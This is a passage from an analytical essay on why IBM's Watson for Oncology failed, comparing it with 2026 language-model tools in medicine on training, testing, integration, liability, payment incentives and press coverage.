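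The trials are consistent with a modest version of the technology explanation, in which weak software was enough to make Watson fail, but strong software does not guarantee better decisions, especially among specialists. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the small effects in the two GPT-4 trials probably understate what current models can do.

### Entering a new specialty

Watson for Oncology covered seven cancers after nearly six years. According to Caroline, its lead trainer, Mark Kris, stepped down as chief of thoracic oncology and saw far fewer patients while he worked on it. Caroline was troubled that the project had taken a doctor like him away from patients.

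A general-purpose language model can attempt cases in almost any specialty on the day of its release. A developer adapts it in three steps that need little of a specialist's time. First, the developer writes instructions in ordinary language, such as which guideline to follow and when to refuse to answer. Second, the developer sets up retrieval, in which software searches approved documents for the passages closest to each question and gives them to the model with the patient's details. Third, specialists test the answers.

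Retrieval also removes two of Watson's weaknesses. Kris's team had to add new cases and retrain Watson when treatment guidelines changed, whereas a hospital that uses retrieval can replace the guideline document the same day. Watson also found its articles after it had ranked the treatments, which is why it cited a study of different patients to support a taxane. A model with retrieval reads the passages before it answers, so they can affect the advice, although the dermatology study shows that its citations can still be wrong.

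The testing can be quite small. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support* (Ulutaş and Pekmezci, 2026), by two doctors at a state hospital in Turkey, compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek on 100 cases that depended on laboratory results. Two experts scored each answer for accuracy, interpretation, management and safety without knowing which model had written it. At five minutes each, the 600 scorings would take 50 hours, or about 17 hours per model. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on 40 rare bone and joint diseases, a field too small to have justified a Watson product.

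If a doctor had spent 15 minutes writing each of Watson's 635 lung-cancer cases, the work would have taken about 160 hours, so case-writing alone doesn't explain why the project took years. Most of the effort probably went into choosing the relevant facts, correcting bad advice and keeping up with new drugs. Language models have removed much of that work.

### The costs that have not fallen

| Cost | Watson for Oncology | A language model in 2026 |
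|---|---|---|
| Teaching it the specialty | Months of specialists' time per cancer | Instructions and a set of documents |
| Updating it | Review the cases and retrain | Replace the documents and test again |
| Testing it | Mostly comparison with doctors' choices | More work per answer, because the output is free text |
| Connecting it to records | Expensive, and some hospitals typed in each case | Still expensive |
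| Liability | The doctor decides | The doctor usually still decides |
| Monitoring it | After each release | After each release, each new model and each changed document |

Language models can be harder to test than Watson was. Once doctors had chosen a treatment, a computer could check whether Watson had marked it green. A language model writes paragraphs, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes how to judge them. Experts write a marking scheme, people or another model apply it, and somebody checks whether the source text supports each statement. Using a model as the marker saves time, but people still have to check that it marks well.

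Clinical trials are even more expensive. Researchers have to randomise doctors or whole institutions, and the primer describes a trade-off in what they measure. Software clearly affects whether a diagnosis is right, but a death has many other possible causes. In the nephrology trial, 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, completed 556 case evaluations. At ten minutes a case, that is about 93 hours to test one way of using a model in one specialty, without any real patients.

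**Connecting the software to hospital records** still causes trouble. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of the health-care executives in a Google Cloud survey had integration and deployment problems. The executives also had trouble with unpredictable costs. IBM charged a fee per patient, which a hospital could budget for, whereas the cost of a language model usually depends on how much text it processes and generates. Arvind Krishna told Masters of Scale in June 2026 that the hourly price of the chips these models run on had doubled in six months.

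**Liability** has changed little in ordinary use, because a doctor who prescribes a drug on a computer's advice is still responsible for the prescription. A careful doctor therefore has to check the advice, and the time this takes reduces the saving. If hospitals let software act without a doctor, someone else will have to accept the risk, and the cost of covering it will be added to the cost of the product.

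Monitoring may have become more expensive. Developers often replace their models, so the version tested in a published study may no longer be on sale, and a new version can get worse at one task while improving at most others. Patients and treatments also change. The Leeds abdominal-pain program, for example, lost much of its accuracy at one hospital over 15 years.

IBM had largely skipped the expensive parts of testing. Training costs have since collapsed, but a company that now wants to sell a properly tested cancer adviser has to pay for trials that IBM never ran, so it saves less overall than it does on training.

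### What hospitals buy and abandon

Hospitals are buying AI without waiting for proof. Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, reported that senior doctors and nurses at large American health systems thought the spending had run ahead of strategic discipline. Condon (2026), in *CFOs struggle to prove AI’s value*, described a Deloitte report that found many of these systems lacked a mature way to attribute financial returns to AI.

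If hospitals spend billions on tools whose returns they can't measure, lack of evidence alone doesn't stop a sale. IBM signed up 230 organisations for its cancer tools without any trial of patient outcomes. This weakens the explanation that Watson failed because IBM lacked evidence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that Watson's buyers may not have known enough to tell marketing claims from clinical validation, although it notes there is no evidence of this at any particular hospital.

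Evidence may matter more for keeping customers than for winning them. Frownfelter wrote in 2021 that 70 to 90 percent of hospitals had an AI strategy, depending on the study. In November 2026, only 2 percent of health-care organisations had scaled AI, according to a KPMG survey reported in ICT&health's *KPMG* (2026). The two figures measure very different things, but they suggest that it is easier to start with AI than to spread it through an organisation.

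*8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists tools that patients ignored and others that Epic's record system made redundant. Baptist Health dropped a virtual navigator, and Renown dropped cameras that used AI to watch for falls. Hospitals can drop tools for these reasons even when the models work well. A separate product is also at a disadvantage when the company that already holds the records adds a similar feature. A move to Epic had earlier helped end a Watson project at MD Anderson, where nobody connected the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new system.

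Many of the products now on sale do less ambitious work than Watson did. Abridge summarises conversations between doctors and patients. Its co-founder, Sandeep Konam, wrote in Quartz's *Where did IBM go wrong with Watson Health* that Watson had been "a hammer looking for a nail". Micromedex uses AI to search drug information. Google's new platform for hospitals automates clinical and administrative tasks, according to *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026). A doctor can check a summary of a conversation from memory a few minutes later, but the result of a cancer treatment may take years to appear.

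A summary also has a clearer financial return. If a tool saves a doctor 30 minutes a day and the doctor's time costs $150 an hour, it saves $75 a day, or $16,500 over 220 working days. A hospital can estimate this before it signs a contract. To value Watson's advice, a hospital would have needed to know how many decisions the advice improved.

### Who pays for better decisions

The strongest support for the financial explanation comes from a 2026 report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. It found that none of the usual ways of paying hospitals suit clinical AI, according to MedCity News' *How should clinical AI be paid for* (2026). These include fee-for-service, where an insurer pays for each treatment or test, and capitation, where it pays a fixed sum per patient for a period.

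A hospital that repeats a lost scan may be paid twice under fee-for-service, but under capitation it bears the cost of the second scan. The institute itself worries that, under fee-for-service, AI will let hospitals deliver and bill for far more services, so that payments grow much faster than the true cost of care. On this view, the payment system rewards AI that produces more billable work, whether or not patients benefit.

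Baily and Kane (2025) add that Americans pay more for health care than people in other rich countries mainly because providers charge more, and that providers largely control the system. Providers would have to accept an AI tool that cut costs, even though those costs are their income. Goldfarb and Teodoridis found more AI skills listed in clinical job advertisements at hospitals with an integrated salary model than at hospitals managed by doctors. This is consistent with the argument, but they cautioned that the pattern probably has more than one cause.

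But hospitals with better incentives have also been slow to buy. In the United States, accountable care organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that can keep part of what they save. Medical Economics (2026) reported that they looked like natural first customers for clinical AI but have been slower to adopt it than expected. Caroline Pearson, who heads the institute, told the magazine that the available payment models often provide no incentive to adopt the technology and risk raising costs. If she is right, changing to capitation alone would not have saved Watson.

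The financial explanation accounts well for the weak American demand for IBM's pay-for-performance tools, but it does less to explain why hospitals in Asia paid for Watson for Oncology. It also does less to explain why Rigshospitalet in Denmark tried the system and rejected it, since the hospital's oncologists disagreed with too much of the advice.

### Whether the press was unfair

In August 2018, John Kelly, who ran IBM Research, answered IBM's critics by saying that its three cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients, nearly double the number six months earlier. The Department of Veterans Affairs had just extended its contract for Watson for Genomics, which had supported almost 3,000 veterans with advanced cancer, according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). This growth is evidence that some customers valued the products, especially the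 genomics tool, but the number of patients reached doesn't measure whether those patients did better.

Kelly was responding to a Wall Street Journal article published the same day. According to *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing* in Becker's Hospital Review, the Journal article described more than a dozen Watson cancer projects that customers had recently halted or cut back.

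Selanikio defended the MD Anderson project by arguing that contracting irregularities had ended it and that the auditors had found nothing wrong with Watson. But the auditors had not examined what the software could do, so the lack of criticism is not evidence in its favour. He was right that journalists sometimes mocked Watson for things that are normal in other software, such as needing continual training.

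The order of events is the best argument against blaming the press. IBM's support for the MD Anderson project ended in September 2016. Meil put the point of no return for Explorys at around the start of 2017, when buyers had realised that the product was not going to develop. STAT's first investigation appeared in September 2017. Bad publicity may well have sped up the decline, but customers were already leaving. Casey Ross, one of STAT's reporters, said that after the first investigation, IBM employees who thought the reporting was accurate sent them internal documents.

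The claim that Watson was early is much better supported than the complaint about the press. The rheumatology trial is the sort of result IBM hoped for. Google's researchers have returned to the idea of giving general doctors a specialist's help, this time in heart disease. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing AMIE, an experimental medical system, with usual care for complex patients. Google's researchers ran the trial before the company had a product to protect, whereas Norden had warned that a rigorous study of Watson for Oncology would be risky because the product was already on sale.

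### Explanations that predict the same thing

The claims that the technology was too weak and that the idea was early are nearly the same claim about the software. Both imply that Watson's advice should have been poor in 2016 and that a later system should do better, so the success of current models doesn't help decide between them. They differ on whether IBM should have sold the product when it did. Kohn's proposal for small demonstrations shows that IBM could have started early without selling treatment advice to hospitals, which weakens the defence that its troubles were simply the result of going first.

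Poor data and poor incentives are also hard to separate, because either could produce pilots that never spread. A hospital may leave its records unconnected because the work is difficult or because nobody will pay for it. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) attributes many of the barriers to adoption to the hidden costs of deployment, so the two explanations partly overlap. If connecting the records costs $300,000 and brings in no money, an executive can truthfully describe the obstacle as technical or financial.

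Lack of evidence also overlaps with lack of payment. If a hospital earns nothing from better decisions, it has little reason to ask for proof that a product improves them, and the seller then has little reason to run a trial. Some hospitals do ask. Philip Payne, who leads AI at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine in St Louis, told Newsweek's conference that his program takes on AI projects only when there is a clear way to measure outcomes.

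Comparing two groups of hospitals could show whether poor data integration or payment is the main obstacle to clinical AI. Some hospitals have well-connected records but earn a fee for each service, while others receive a fixed sum per patient but have scattered records. If clinical AI spread faster in the first group, the main obstacle would be integration, and if it spread faster in the second, it would be payment. The slow start of clinical AI in accountable care organisations hints that payment is not the whole problem, but it doesn't settle the question, because their records may be no better connected than anyone else's.
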